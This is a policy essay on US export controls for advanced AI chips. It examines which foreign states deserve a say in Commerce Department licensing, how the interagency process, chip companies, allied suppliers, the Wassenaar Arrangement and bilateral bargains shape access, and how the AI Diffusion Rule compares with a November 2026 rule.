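The United States is a sovereign equal too, which is a problem for the first premise. Equality gives Malaysia the same right to control its exports as the United States has, but no right to American goods. Kumar concedes that states have a generally recognised right to control exports and that international law limits it only modestly. Equality supports Malaysia's case more strongly when BIS regulates a resale between two Malaysian companies, because Malaysia's government has the primary claim to regulate that trade. Even then, the natural remedy is for the United States to stop interfering, and giving Malaysia a say in US decisions would be second best.

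The international lawyer Eyal Benvenisti argues instead that sovereignty itself brings duties to outsiders. In a summary of his theory in *AJIL Symposium*, Benvenisti (2013) says a state may favour its own citizens but must at least consider the interests of foreigners it affects and give them a voice in its decisions. It must also accommodate their interests when it loses nothing by doing so. These duties apply even if other states don't reciprocate, although that can affect what the state decides. Benvenisti thinks international law already contains traces of these duties, for example in rules against abusing a right.

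The International Court of Justice used the phrase "trustees of humanity" in its 2025 opinion on climate change, and Benvenisti (2026), in *Trustees of Humanity*, reads the opinion as support for several parts of this theory. But the court was discussing what states owe to future generations, which falls far short of establishing a legal duty to consult Indonesia about chip controls.

States can also base a claim on need by appealing to the right to development. The United Nations' *Declaration on the Right to Development* (1986) says that states have a duty to cooperate with each other in ensuring development. According to the United Nations legal library, it passed with 146 votes in favour, and the United States cast the only vote against. The declaration is not binding. Article 2 makes the human person the central subject of development, so a government that wanted chips for its secret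 police could hardly rely on it.

A binding covenant on the right to development may follow, as the UN Human Rights Council has sent a draft to the General Assembly. Mussi (2026), in *The Draft International Covenant on the Right to Development*, considers the draft a major step forward because it would place specific obligations on the states that join, but notes that it still relies on the declaration's abstract and aspirational norms. In November 2024, a General Assembly committee voted 129 to 25, with 30 abstentions, for a resolution that took note of the draft, according to the Third World Network. Chile abstained, and its delegate said in remarks published by the Global Policy Forum that a binding treaty needed broader consensus and complete clarity about what the right contains. For now, a country can use the right to development to embarrass the United States, but not to compel it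 to grant a hearing or a licence.

### The case for deciding without them

The United States has a strong case for keeping these decisions to itself and perhaps a few allies. People expect their government to control exports of dangerous goods. If an American chip helps guide a missile, that missile may kill American soldiers or their allies, and voters will hold their own government responsible for granting the licence. Its officials therefore have good reason to want the final say.

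Consultation also gives buyers time to order chips before controls take effect. A Chinese company that learns in March of a licence requirement planned for June will order in April. Keeping the consultation confidential may not prevent this, since any official who profits from the trade has a reason to leak the plans.

No procedure can fully reconcile protecting sources with letting governments see the evidence behind an accusation. Suppose BIS knows about a smuggling network because an employee of a reseller has been talking to American investigators. The employee may lose his job or worse if BIS shows the file to the reseller's government, but if BIS shows only a summary, that government will complain, perhaps rightly, that it can't answer accusations it hasn't seen.

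A state targeted by a control should not have a veto over it. The Wassenaar Arrangement works by consensus, and Russia is a member. Kumar reports that since invading Ukraine in 2022, Russia has effectively blocked the group from adding controls on emerging technologies, including advanced semiconductors. The United States and some allies have since adopted controls outside the group. The governments most eager to take part may be those that would gain most from delay. Even without a veto, a target can obstruct a control by asking for more evidence, disputing every definition and lobbying countries that sell to it.

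These arguments justify much of the exclusion, but not all of it. BIS, like the club of three supplier states, could hear complaints and publish its criteria without giving anyone a veto or exposing its informants. When speed matters, it can impose a control first and hold the hearing soon afterwards. A country's right to control its own exports also gives the United States less reason to exclude Malaysia when the goods are leaving Taiwan.

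### Three claimants

Macdonald (2024), in *The All-Affected Principle and Global Political Legitimacy*, argues that the type of inclusion people need should vary from one institution to another. It should also vary between claimants. Considered separately, and before weighing the case for exclusion, the three arguments support these forms of voice:

| Claimant | Being affected | Being coerced | Equality and development |
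|---|---|---|---|
| A rival that the control targets | A hearing on civilian harm and factual errors | Little for buyers; more for its companies operating abroad | Talks between governments |
| A third country suspected of diversion | A hearing on the evidence and on harm to innocent buyers | A part in making the rules that bind its companies | Consultation on rules that govern trade inside its borders |
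| A poor country that buys few chips | Consideration of its needs when officials write the rules | Very little | A political claim to cooperation |

China, the rival these controls target, has a great deal at stake, but much of that doesn't justify giving it a say. Its army wants better weapons, and the controls exist to frustrate that interest. Chinese cancer researchers have a better claim, as does a company that BIS has mistaken for a military supplier. China can also fairly ask whether a control serves security at all. Jai Vipra, a technology policy researcher, argues in *The threat of on-chip AI hardware controls* that American chip controls mix national security with industrial policy, and other countries would also benefit from an answer to that criticism.

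The case for exclusion is strongest for China, however. It should not vote on the control, receive advance notice of it or see the evidence behind it. It should still have a right to know the published grounds, point out mistakes and negotiate. A rival that could offer credible inspections in return for chips would need a way to propose that deal.

Malaysia, the suspected country, has the best claim of the three, because all three arguments apply to it and it isn't the enemy. Shortly after the AI Diffusion Rule appeared, Raj Shekhar, who works on responsible AI at India's software industry association, wrote that the United States could plausibly extend its controls to countries that help others evade them, provided it identified those countries from evidence and not speculation. Malaysia can hold the United States to that condition only if it knows roughly what the evidence is. BIS could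 tell it without exposing an informant by describing the pattern it found, such as servers that customs records show entering Malaysia but that no data centre there can account for. Malaysia might then show that half of the missing servers are in a warehouse in Johor, or arrest the people who moved the rest.

Malaysia should not also have a vote in its own case, because its interest is too strong, just as a company director shouldn't vote on a contract with his brother. General rules about diversion are different, since they bind Malaysian companies and depend on Malaysian customs officers to work. The all-subjected principle, if taken seriously, would give Malaysia a real part in writing those rules. If Malaysian ministers were found to be protecting the smugglers, the government would lose most of its claim to be consulted, but a local hospital with a clean record would still be entitled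 to explain why it needed its chips.

A low-income country's only large public university might want 64 chips to forecast floods and study crop diseases. The country's claim to a say would seem trivial if measured by its chip purchases. It would be stronger under Abizadeh's idea of giving a greater say to people with fewer alternatives, since the university may have no other way to do the work. But the country may not need a licence today, and a shortage of money or electricity may be a far bigger obstacle than BIS's controls. If so, it has little reason yet to complain about them.

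A small country's interest is mainly in how future rules are written. The AI Diffusion Rule would have restricted about 150 countries, by Shekhar's count, and most of them had done nothing to arouse suspicion. A small government can't follow every American rule or send lawyers to Washington over an order of 64 chips, so a regional body such as the African Union would have to speak for many countries, perhaps to ask for an exemption for small orders. The need for secrecy or speed is a poor reason to refuse to listen, because drafting such an exemption exposes no informants and is seldom urgent.

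## Who decides which states get chips

BIS, part of the Commerce Department, is the obvious place for a regional body to request an exemption for small orders. Its power comes from the Export Control Reform Act, which, according to the GAO, the audit agency of the US Congress, authorises the president to regulate exports and tells the president to do so primarily through the Commerce Department. Other departments, chip companies and some foreign governments also affect the outcome, to very different degrees. The table ranks their kinds of influence from strongest to weakest.

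| Kind of voice | What it allows | Who has it over American chip controls |
|---|---|---|
| Deciding | Making the rule or granting the licence | The US president and the departments that act for the president |
| Blocking | Stopping or delaying what others want | Officials inside those departments; supplier states, for controls that need their help |
| Bargaining | Trading something for chips or a milder rule | China, Saudi Arabia, the United Arab Emirates (UAE) |
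| Being consulted | Giving a view beforehand, by invitation | Allied governments, and companies with access to senior officials |
| Commenting | Writing to BIS, often after a rule is in force | Anyone |
| Being told | Reading the rule when BIS publishes it | Most other governments |

This order has little to do with who deserves a say. Malaysia has a better claim to one than China does, but far less to bargain with.

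### Inside the US government

The Taiwanese server maker that wants to ship H100s to Kuala Lumpur applies to BIS, but BIS doesn't decide alone. An executive order that President Clinton issued in 1995 set up the procedure:

1. BIS checks the application and sends it to the Departments of State, Defense and Energy, which have 30 days to recommend approval or refusal.
2. If the departments disagree, a committee of their officials discusses the case, and its chair, whom the Commerce Department appoints, decides.
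3. A department that objects can appeal to a committee of more senior officials, which votes, then to a cabinet-level board and finally to the president.

State, Defense or Energy can delay a licence by appealing, but none of them can veto it. Neither the Taiwanese company nor the Malaysian government has a seat on any of these committees.

A similar committee decides who goes on the Entity List. Curi and Caputo (2026) explain in *Scoop*, a report for the news site Axios, that Commerce leads the committee, State, Defense and Energy are members, and the Treasury is consulted when appropriate. A majority can add a company, but removing one takes a unanimous vote, so any member can block a removal.

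These procedures do little to stop the lead department from stalling. In 2024, BIS began looking into Megaspeed, a Singapore data-centre company that US officials suspect of sending Nvidia chips to China. *Scoop*, another Axios report (Caputo and Curi, 2026), says President Trump approved action against suspected diverters in May, in August and on November 5, 2026, but Commerce had still not acted by November 11. According to the report, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick warned at the November 5 meeting in the Oval Office that the restrictions would start a trade war with China. Trump telephoned Elon Musk, sided with the other cabinet members present and told Lutnick to go ahead. After leaving the meeting, Lutnick offered to develop some options and come back.

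Much of this account comes from six unnamed people, some of whom only heard about the discussions from others. The Commerce Department denies that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent confronted Lutnick over Megaspeed earlier that day, and the two men have been rivals since both wanted to run the Treasury. But parts of the dispute are public. AFP's *Political fallout widens in Nvidia spy scandal* (2026) reports comments by Bessent that amounted to "a rare rebuke of one cabinet department by another". The scandal concerns a Megaspeed employee whom US intelligence suspects of working for China. Curi and Caputo also checked the Federal Register, where BIS publishes its rules, and found that Commerce had added no companies to the Entity List in more than a year.

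Two days after AFP's report, BIS released the November 2026 rule and credited it to the Treasury and the National Security Council, the president's security staff. The timing suggests that the rest of the cabinet had lost patience with Commerce and bypassed it. The Treasury has no regular part in reviewing chip licences and only an occasional one in Entity List decisions, yet by BIS's account it helped write the rule, which made Malaysia, Brazil and three other countries subject to licensing. A Malaysian diplomat who had spent the year building relationships at BIS would therefore have been lobbying the wrong department. Lutnick has agreed to answer questions in Congress about some of this and is due before the Senate Banking Committee on December 17 (U.S. Department of Commerce, 2026).

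### What chip companies can do

No company has a vote in these decisions, but Nvidia has had ready access to the officials who make them. Its chief executive, Jensen Huang, has argued to Trump and Lutnick that selling China less powerful chips makes the United States safer, because it keeps Chinese developers dependent on American technology and weakens their reason to build their own. Caputo and Curi say he has largely convinced both men. In January 2026, BIS opened case-by-case review for chips up to the level of Nvidia's H200, a change Nvidia had lobbied hard for.

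That is ordinary lobbying, and the argument may be right, but contact with officials during an investigation is more troubling. *Nvidia Intervened in US Government Probe* (Yildirim, 2026) relays a Bloomberg report that Nvidia's general counsel telephoned the head of BIS, Jeffrey Kessler, in late summer 2025 to ask about the agency's part in a Singaporean case involving a Megaspeed executive. BIS staff then faced limits on their investigation and had to send any request to Nvidia through Kessler. The New York Times went further, reporting that the Commerce Department halted the investigation after Nvidia's lawyer intervened, according to *Commerce halted its Megaspeed probe after Nvidia's lawyer stepped in* (Stanciuc, 2026).

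The order of events doesn't prove that the call stopped the investigation. The Justice Department also asked BIS to pause its case, so the investigation could have stopped without any pressure from Nvidia. Commerce says it acted "strictly by the book", and no charges or court filings are public, according to Public Trust Tracker's *Commerce Department's Megaspeed export-control inquiry and its transfer to the Justice Department* (2026), an entry on a website that follows allegations of official misconduct. If the reports are accurate, however, Nvidia could telephone the head of the agency while his staff were investigating one of its customers, and few foreign ministers could do the same to discuss a hospital's licence.

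Companies may also have helped stop a new worldwide licensing rule. Bloomberg revealed on March 5, 2026 that BIS was drafting one, and that afternoon Nvidia's shares fell 1.7 per cent and AMD's fell 2 per cent. By March 13 the government had withdrawn the draft. Fudan University's *The Trump Administration's New AI Export Review Shift* (2026), an analysis from Shanghai that is generally critical of American policy, reports alarm in the industry but also sharp disagreement inside the White House, where one official said the draft did not reflect the president's views. Either the industry's alarm or the White House disagreement could have been enough to stop the rule.

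Officials need to hear from chip companies, whose complaints about the earlier measure of chip power helped BIS arrive at TPP. But the companies made those complaints in written comments that anyone could read and answer, which is not possible when they telephone officials.

### What supplier states can refuse

Washington also needs help from abroad. After the October 2022 controls, an American official told Reuters that they would "lose effectiveness over time if other countries don't join us". The quotation appears in CSIS's *Understanding U.S. Allies’ Current Legal Authority*, a survey by a Washington think tank of what allied governments can do under their own laws. Four suppliers matter most:

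| Supplier state | What it could withhold | Its power to act alone |
|---|---|---|
| Netherlands | ASML's lithography machines, including the most advanced type, which no other company makes | EU law lets a member state control unlisted goods for public security or human rights; no list of restricted buyers |
| Japan | Other essential chipmaking equipment | A trade law of 1949 allows new controls on goods; its list of restricted buyers covers weapons of mass destruction and some military uses |
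| South Korea | High-bandwidth memory and some equipment | Can control goods and some buyers; a separate law protects industrial technology |
| Taiwan | Manufacture of the most advanced chips | Can control goods and buyers, and restricts how its citizens and companies help China's chip industry |

All four can therefore impose controls on goods that no international body has listed. CSIS concludes that when allies have failed to match American controls, it was only partly because they lacked the legal power. A government that could act but chooses not to has a real say, because the United States must then persuade, compensate or threaten it.

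The Netherlands and Japan used their influence over the controls in 2023, mainly to agree to them on their own terms. Both announced in March that they would restrict exports of chipmaking equipment. Japan's licence requirements, which covered 23 types of equipment, took effect in July, and the Dutch requirement took effect in September. Chinese companies stocked up in the meantime. China's imports of such equipment rose from $2.9 billion in June and July 2022 to $5 billion in the same months of 2023, with most of it coming from the Netherlands and Japan, according to a Financial Times analysis cited by CSIS.

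The measures were also milder than the American ones. Before the two governments announced them, Kevin Wolf, a former head of export administration at Commerce, told the US Senate that he expected three gaps. Dutch and Japanese citizens could still help Chinese factories make advanced chips, which American citizens needed a licence to do. Neither government would have anything like the Entity List for Chinese chip companies, and neither would specifically control items used in China's own production of chipmaking machines. Reuters reported that Japan would not presume that export applications should be denied, so its officials could still approve a sale that BIS would almost certainly have refused.

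In 2019 Japan began requiring licences to export three chipmaking chemicals to South Korea, but the control covered only goods leaving Japan. Japanese companies legally avoided it by moving production to their subsidiaries in South Korea. The American foreign direct product rule is meant to close that kind of gap, and no ally has a real equivalent.

Allies' reluctance is easy to understand. China's ambassador to The Hague warned in 2022 that Dutch alignment with the United States would "not be without consequences", and equipment makers in both countries have many Chinese customers. Park argues that because the costs fall unevenly on allied economies, Washington must acknowledge and offset them if it wants cooperation to last. American policy has also been hard to follow. Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026) objects that Washington has loosened controls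 on some advanced chips while Congress has pushed to tighten them, and names the Netherlands, Taiwan and Japan among the places where this makes industrial planning difficult. A Dutch official who persuades ASML to give up a Chinese order may find months later that an American competitor has permission to sell.

The United States can also limit the effect of a country's refusal. In December 2024, BIS extended the foreign direct product rule to foreign chipmaking equipment containing any amount of American-origin chips. CSIS considers that this definition covers practically every chip in the world, because it includes chips made with American machines. The expanded rule covered South Korean equipment and high-bandwidth memory even when shipped from South Korea, although the country might earn an exemption by adopting equivalent controls. If Seoul declined, its companies would still have to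 follow American rules.

Even a successful refusal would mostly affect what China can build. The Netherlands can decide whether a factory in Shanghai gets a lithography machine, but it can't give a Thai university permission to buy an Nvidia chip. The Dutch government could in principle demand easier chip access for Thailand in exchange for restricting ASML's exports. But that would use up influence it needs for its own companies, so Thailand shouldn't count on it.

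### The Wassenaar Arrangement and the problem of consensus

The Wassenaar Arrangement already gives more states an equal voice. Its lists cover conventional arms and dual-use goods, which have both civilian and military uses. Adding an item requires consensus, so Malta formally has as much power to block one as the United States.

The Wassenaar Arrangement started work in 1996 with 33 members and has since grown to 42, according to the WTO. Most of Europe belongs, including Russia and Ukraine, and so do Argentina, Australia, Canada, India, Japan, Mexico, New Zealand, South Africa, South Korea, Turkey and the United States. None of the five countries that BIS named in November 2026 is a member. China, the main target of the controls, and Taiwan, where most advanced AI chips are made, are not members either.

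The Wassenaar Arrangement describes itself as open "on a global and non-discriminatory basis" to new members that meet its criteria. NTI's *Wassenaar Arrangement*, a profile by an American non-profit that works on weapons threats, lists the main ones. A state must make or export arms or related dual-use goods, have a policy against selling them to countries whose behavior causes concern, adhere to international non-proliferation rules, and have fully effective export controls.

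Malaysia and Singapore have large semiconductor industries and could probably meet the Wassenaar Arrangement's requirement that members produce relevant goods. A country that only buys chips could not meet it, even with effective customs enforcement. Every existing member must also agree to admit a new one, so Russia could keep Singapore out. The arrangement has no observers, so countries that are not admitted cannot sit in on its meetings.

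Membership in the arrangement would be worth less than it seems, because the important chip controls are set elsewhere. Members can usually add items only once a year, and CSIS estimates that an addition can take up to three years even without obstruction. Russia's obstruction since 2022 has added to the delays. The founding document also says the arrangement "will not be directed against any state or group of states", which rules out a list aimed openly at China.

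Some members have responded with what CSIS calls "Wassenaar minus one". Like-minded governments informally agree on an item, and each adds it to its own national list without asking Russia. This is much faster, and a government can still decline. But an informal group has no admission criteria. Mexico and South Africa can veto decisions in Wassenaar but have no right to join these informal talks. Brazil, which isn't a Wassenaar member, can't find out what it would have to do to join them.

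Russia's conduct is a strong reason not to give every member a veto, especially over controls that would hamper Russia's war, but a weaker reason not to consult the other 41 members.

### Buying a way in

Countries outside these groups can sometimes get chips by offering the US government something it wants. In November 2025, the Commerce Department approved exports equivalent to as many as 35,000 of Nvidia's Blackwell chips, a newer generation than the H100, to two companies in Saudi Arabia and the UAE. Fudan University reports that in 2025 the UAE also accepted American security conditions, including removing equipment made by the Chinese company Huawei, and pledged to invest about $1.4 trillion in American energy and AI projects over ten years, more than twice its annual economic output. The UAE may not invest the full amount, but few governments could credibly make a pledge that large.

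The draft that BIS withdrew in March 2026 would have made such terms more general. According to press reports of its contents:

- Buyers of fewer than 1,000 of Nvidia's GB300 processors, which belong to the Blackwell generation, would have faced the lightest requirements.
- Buyers of more than that would probably have needed the US government's approval before they could seek a licence.
- For projects above 200,000 GB300s, the host government would have had to give security assurances, and the recipient would have had to make a "matching investment" in American AI.

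The draft rule would have had some benefits for small countries. A university that wanted 64 chips for flood forecasts would have fallen well inside the lightest tier, and its government would have known in advance what a larger order required. Saif Khan, a national security official under President Biden, accepted that the rule might prevent diversion but thought its worldwide scope suggested that the administration wanted "negotiation leverage with allies". He was surely right about that, because investing in a data centre in Texas doesn't make it harder to smuggle chips out of one in Jakarta.

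China has obtained more than any of the governments that BIS accuses of nothing worse than lax enforcement. In September 2025, BIS issued the Affiliates Rule, which extended restrictions on listed companies to their affiliates. On October 9, China announced sweeping controls on rare earths, metals that manufacturers need for magnets and electronics. After Trump met President Xi Jinping in South Korea, BIS (2025) suspended the Affiliates Rule, but only from November 10, 2025 to November 9, 2026. According to *BIS Issues One Year Suspension of Affiliates Rule Expansion*, a note by the law firm Squire Patton Boggs, China agreed in exchange to suspend its October controls and issue general licences for rare earths, gallium, germanium, antimony and graphite.

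The January 2026 rule on H200-class chips also has the character of a deal. Trump agreed to the sales in return for a 25 per cent tariff, Caputo and Curi report. BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) adds conditions that protect American customers as well as American security. An exporter must certify that:

- sales to China will not delay any order from a customer in the United States;
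- chip factories will not divert capacity from similar or better chips for American users;
- the Chinese recipient will screen its own customers, to keep unauthorised users from reaching the chips remotely.

If production runs short, the exporter must serve American buyers before Chinese ones, but it has no duty to protect a buyer in Brazil from a longer wait. BIS and the other reviewing departments still decide each application, and BIS expected to receive about 100 more a year. It changed the rule without first inviting public comment, so Brazil had no formal opportunity to raise its concern about longer waits.

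Washington also offers chips as part of a larger package. Trump created what became the American AI Exports Program by executive order in July 2025. In March 2026, Commerce invited groups of American companies to propose exports of complete AI systems, from chips and data storage to models and applications. Some groups will offer a standing package to any approved market, while others can form around one opportunity and supply only the parts it needs. The commerce secretary chooses the groups in consultation with other departments, including State and Energy. As a customer, a foreign government can turn down a package, or perhaps prompt companies to put one together, but it has no role in deciding which countries or companies qualify.

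The State Department launched Pax Silica in December 2025 to coordinate supply chains for AI, from minerals to finished chips. Japan, South Korea and Singapore were among the early signatories, and Qatar, the UAE and India joined in the first months of 2026. Signing gives a government a place in talks about supply but no vote on the licensing rules of the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS). Eleven months after the launch, BIS put Singapore among the five countries it considered a high risk for diversion.

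### Does a bargain count as a say?

Bargaining arguably does give a country a say. The UAE had to agree to the deal, and it could have kept its Huawei equipment and gone without the chips. A government with something to trade can change the result, whereas one with only a right to be heard can be politely refused. Supporters of consultation sometimes overlook that officials may do little with a well-argued submission from a country they don't need to please.

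A state's bargaining power is unrelated to the reasons for giving it a say: how badly a decision hurts its people, whether BIS regulates its companies from abroad, and whether its government has done anything wrong. China can bargain with rare earths and the UAE with money, but a country with neither may get nothing despite having stronger grounds for complaint. It may even end up worse off if scarce chips go to the states that could bargain for them.

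A bargain can also weaken the pressure for fairer rules, because the governments best able to demand published criteria and an independent review are also the most likely to obtain chips without them. Once the UAE has its licences, it has little reason to lobby on Malaysia's behalf and some reason to keep its own terms private in case a competitor asks for the same.

Only some of the conditions in the Gulf bargain could become a fair rule for other countries. Removing suspect equipment and screening customers are directly relevant to preventing diversion, and Malaysia could do both. BIS could turn these conditions into a general rule by publishing them and promising to treat every country that met them alike. Requiring a $1.4 trillion investment would be unfair because it would reserve chips for rich countries without showing that those countries were any safer.

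## How countries are classified and what reasons they are given

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) should put countries that pose the same risk of diversion in the same class, and if it separates two countries, it should be able to name a difference that bears on that risk. Thai officials can't check whether BIS has treated Thailand like comparable countries unless they know its reasons for classifying them. Congress set a similar standard in the Export Control Reform Act, which requires BIS's rules to be "transparent, predictable, and timely", as quoted in the bureau's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025).

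In the AI Diffusion Rule, BIS tried to classify every country in the world for access to AI chips and published its reasons. BIS never enforced the rule. The November 2026 rule that rescinded it restricts far fewer countries and explains less.

### Three groups and a cap

The AI Diffusion Rule would have required a licence to send advanced AI chips anywhere, but would have relaxed that requirement depending on the buyer's country.

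The top group consisted of the United States and 18 others: Canada, the United Kingdom, Norway, Japan, South Korea, Taiwan, Australia, New Zealand and ten members of the European Union (France, Germany, Italy, Spain, Belgium, the Netherlands, Ireland, Denmark, Sweden and Finland). Companies based there could generally have bought chips without a licence if they certified, among other things, that they would not pass them to companies from outside the group. The bottom group consisted of Macau and the countries under a US arms embargo, including China. BIS would have continued to refuse applications for this group by default. Every other country was in the middle group.

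For a middle-group country, BIS would have approved applications by default until the chips it had licensed reached a total of 790 million TPP for the years 2025 to 2027. After that it would have refused them. An H100 has a TPP of 15,832, so the sum is:

790,000,000 ÷ 15,832 ≈ 49,900

The cap was therefore about 50,000 H100s per country. Chips that arrived before 2025 did not count, and a chip that broke would have stopped counting. Because BIS set the cap in TPP, a country that bought more powerful chips would have reached it with fewer of them.

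The cap of 50,000 chips was low for a country that wanted a large AI industry, but the rule included several ways to exceed it.

| Route for a middle-group country | Limit in TPP | Roughly, in H100s |
|---|---|---|
| Small orders, per buyer per year | 26.9 million | 1,700 |
| Ordinary licences, whole country, 2025–2027 | 790 million | 50,000 |
| The same, after a government agreement | up to 1,580 million | 100,000 |
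| Approved national operator, per company, early 2025 | 633 million | 40,000 |
| Approved national operator, per company, 2027 | 5,064 million | 320,000 |

A small order would not have needed a licence if the buyer certified that it was within its annual limit. The exemption covered only chips obtained directly from the exporter, not through a distributor. BIS planned to count only licensed chips towards the country cap, so small orders would not have used any of it. A public university that ordered 64 H100s for flood forecasts would have used less than a twentieth of its annual limit.

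Approved operators were data-centre companies that had passed a security review by the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) and other departments. A company from the middle group could have applied to build in a particular country, and its chips would not have counted towards that country's cap. Several such companies could have operated in the same country. By 2027 a single one could have owned more than six times as much computing power as the ordinary cap allowed the whole country. BIS explained that it had set the company limits about 12 months behind the cluster size it expected developers to need for the most advanced models. It gave no comparable explanation for the country cap of 790 million.

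Companies from the top group could have applied for a status that would have let them build anywhere outside the bottom group under one authorisation. They could have put no more than 25 per cent of their AI computing power outside the top group, and no more than 7 per cent in any one country outside it. American companies would also have had to keep at least half of theirs in the United States.

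Finally, a government could have had its country's cap raised by up to 100 per cent by giving Washington assurances that it would protect the chips. The list that BIS reserved in the regulations for such governments was empty on the day the rule appeared.

### Why Poland and India were in the middle

BIS gave two criteria for the top group. The government had to have measures to prevent diversion, and the country had to have "an ecosystem that will enable and encourage firms" to use advanced AI in the common security and foreign-policy interests of the United States and its allies.

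The first criterion is fairly clear, though BIS did not say how good the measures had to be. The second is much vaguer, and BIS stated it inconsistently. Later in the same document, when explaining its controls on the trained parameters of AI models, BIS justified an identical list of countries by an ecosystem that would encourage activities with "significant economic benefits". This is a different test, since a country with a strong software industry and a foreign policy at odds with Washington's might meet the economic version but not the earlier one.

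It is hard to see from the criteria why some countries were on the list and others were not. Ten members of the European Union were on it and 17 were not, including Poland, Portugal and Greece. All 27 apply the same EU regulation on exports of dual-use goods. Each enforces it through its own authorities, so the quality of enforcement may have varied, but BIS did not report any differences. Polish officials who wanted their country added to the list therefore could not have known whether to hire customs inspectors or try to attract AI companies.

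The division would also have separated countries within the EU's single market. A lorry can carry a server from Berlin to Warsaw without a customs check, but under the AI Diffusion Rule, a German buyer that had used the licence exemption would have had to promise not to send the server there without BIS's permission. A Polish company could not have qualified for the exemption by building its data centre in Germany, because the exemption depended on where both the company's headquarters and the chips were.

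India was also in the middle group, although it belongs to the Wassenaar Arrangement, which expects its members to have fully effective export controls. Taiwan does not belong but was in the top group. Two reasons might have justified this difference. Taiwan manufactures the chips, so capping its supply would achieve little, and India has long bought weapons from Russia. BIS published neither reason.

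Equal treatment can also fail when officials treat very different countries alike. India and Malta would have had the same ordinary cap of 50,000 chips, or one H100 for every 29,000 Indians and one for every 11 or so Maltese. BIS could justify ignoring population in a limit on clusters, because a cluster large enough to train a dangerous model is equally dangerous in either country. But 50,000 chips divided among 200 Indian hospitals, universities and companies do not make such a cluster, and the limits on individual operators dealt with the danger more directly.

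Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Artificial Intelligence Diffusion as Biden Exits* reports that industry and American partners and allies protested against the effects of the AI diffusion rule, and that BIS promised a replacement when it abandoned the rule in May 2025. The agency said the rule would have burdened American companies and damaged relations with dozens of countries by reducing them to second-tier status. The change of government was probably just as important a reason. The Biden administration published the rule five days before leaving office and delayed compliance until May, leaving its successor to decide whether to enforce it. It is not known whether the rule would have prevented diversion.

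### Five countries and one ground

The November 2026 rule adds Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil to the countries for which exporters need a licence, but does not affect most of the old middle group. In its summary, the Bureau of Industry and Security gives the reason as the "higher-than-normal risk of diversion". A few pages later, it describes the same five countries as destinations with "an unacceptable risk of diversion".

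The two phrases set different standards. Some countries will always be riskier than normal, even if smuggling becomes rare, but calling a risk unacceptable implies a judgement about how much risk is too much. In its summary of the rule and its outline of the changes, BIS does not say what level of risk is normal, how it measures risk or where it set the threshold.

They also give no evidence about any individual country, such as a seizure in Thailand, figures for Indonesian chip imports or a failure by Malaysian customs. BIS's statement announcing the rule refers to "data centers in third countries" and doesn't name any of the five. An informed reader can guess that Singapore is included because of Megaspeed, but a guess gives Singapore's government no specific claim to answer, and Megaspeed can't explain why the other four are included.

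Brazil is the oddest case because it is on a different continent from the rest. The Brazilian Report's *Washington makes Brazil ask permission for AI chips* (2026), an article in an English-language newsletter about the country, complains that the rule groups Brazil with four Southeast Asian hubs "and never explains why". It suggests that the most likely explanation is a large data centre under construction at the north-eastern port of Pecém, planned by TikTok, the video app developed by the Chinese company ByteDance.

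If that is the reason, it raises further questions. BIS already required a licence for chips going to any company headquartered in China, wherever the data centre was. If a Brazilian company owned the chips and ByteDance only used them remotely, the new rule's separate control on data centres could apply. That control exempts "commercial recommender systems", such as the software social media companies use to choose what to show their users, because BIS considers them less of a threat. TikTok is best known for that kind of software. BIS may fear, reasonably, that ByteDance would also train advanced models at Pecém, but that concern would be about one site, and the licence requirement also applies to a hospital in São Paulo, 2,000 kilometres away.

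The Commerce Secretary may also add any country to the list after consulting either the Secretary of State or the president's national security adviser. Commerce can therefore add a country without consulting the State Department, which is responsible for relations with it. BIS's summary describes no procedure for removing a country.

Being on the list affects companies that design chips as well as those that buy them. An advanced logic chip is presumed to be a controlled data-centre chip, and the new rule leaves fewer ways to rebut that presumption when the designer is in a country that needs a licence. According to Morrison Foerster, the location of the designer's parent company's headquarters can matter too. A start-up in Singapore that designs a chip for cars or cameras may therefore have more trouble getting it made than a competitor in France.

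### A control that looks at customers

The part of the November 2026 rule about data centres works on a different principle. It applies everywhere, including France and Japan, and depends on whom a data centre serves. An exporter needs a licence if it knows that the chips will go to a data centre that gives companies headquartered in Macau or an arms-embargoed country access to more than 12 million TPP of computing power. In H100s:

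12,000,000 ÷ 15,832 ≈ 758

A data centre can let such companies use up to about 760 H100s before the requirement applies. An operator can't avoid it by spreading the chips over several buildings, because BIS adds together data centres that are networked to work as one. A change of use can also trigger the requirement, so it can apply even if the Chinese customer arrives after the chips are delivered. BIS reviews applications case by case.

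This rule treats like cases alike much better than a list of countries does. The same test applies to the customers of an operator in Lyon and one in Johor, and either operator can stay below the threshold by turning business away. The rule is harsher on operators who already had such customers. They have 90 days to obtain a licence, although BIS had reaffirmed its 2009 advice on remote computing in 2014 (*BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities*). Morrison Foerster calls some of the agency's claims about the legal status of earlier arrangements "significant but contestable".

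BIS presumably also uses a country list because a control on data centres does nothing about chips that never reach one. A reseller in Malaysia who ships servers to Shenzhen, for example, has no remote customers to count. Licensing every shipment gives BIS a chance to look at the reseller first. That purpose is sensible, but it makes the choice of countries very important, and BIS has explained that choice less than any other part of the controls.

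### How the two rules compare

| | AI Diffusion Rule (never enforced) | November 2026 rule |
|---|---|---|
| Published criteria | Two for the top group, one of them stated in two ways | Risk of diversion, with no stated measure or threshold |
| Reasons for each country | None | None in the summary or the outline of changes |
| Route to better treatment | A government agreement could double the cap; companies could seek approval; no procedure for joining the top group | A power to add countries; no removal procedure in the summary |
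| Domestic and foreign companies | Favoured companies from all 19 top-group members | Exempts only companies with a US headquarters or parent, subject to reporting |

The AI Diffusion Rule had better criteria, though they were still poor, and it was clearly better at showing a country how to improve its position. A Thai minister could have read it and learned that assurances about security might bring another 50,000 H100s. Licence applicants were even invited to name the foreign officials whom the US government should contact about such assurances. The rule's great fault was its breadth, since it would have restricted well over a hundred countries that nobody had accused of anything. That may be worse than restricting five for an undisclosed reason, though a government among the five might reasonably think the opposite.

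Small buyers in those five countries are probably worse off too. The AI Diffusion Rule would have exempted the 64 chips for flood forecasts, but BIS's summary of the new rule mentions only one exemption from the country requirement, for American companies.

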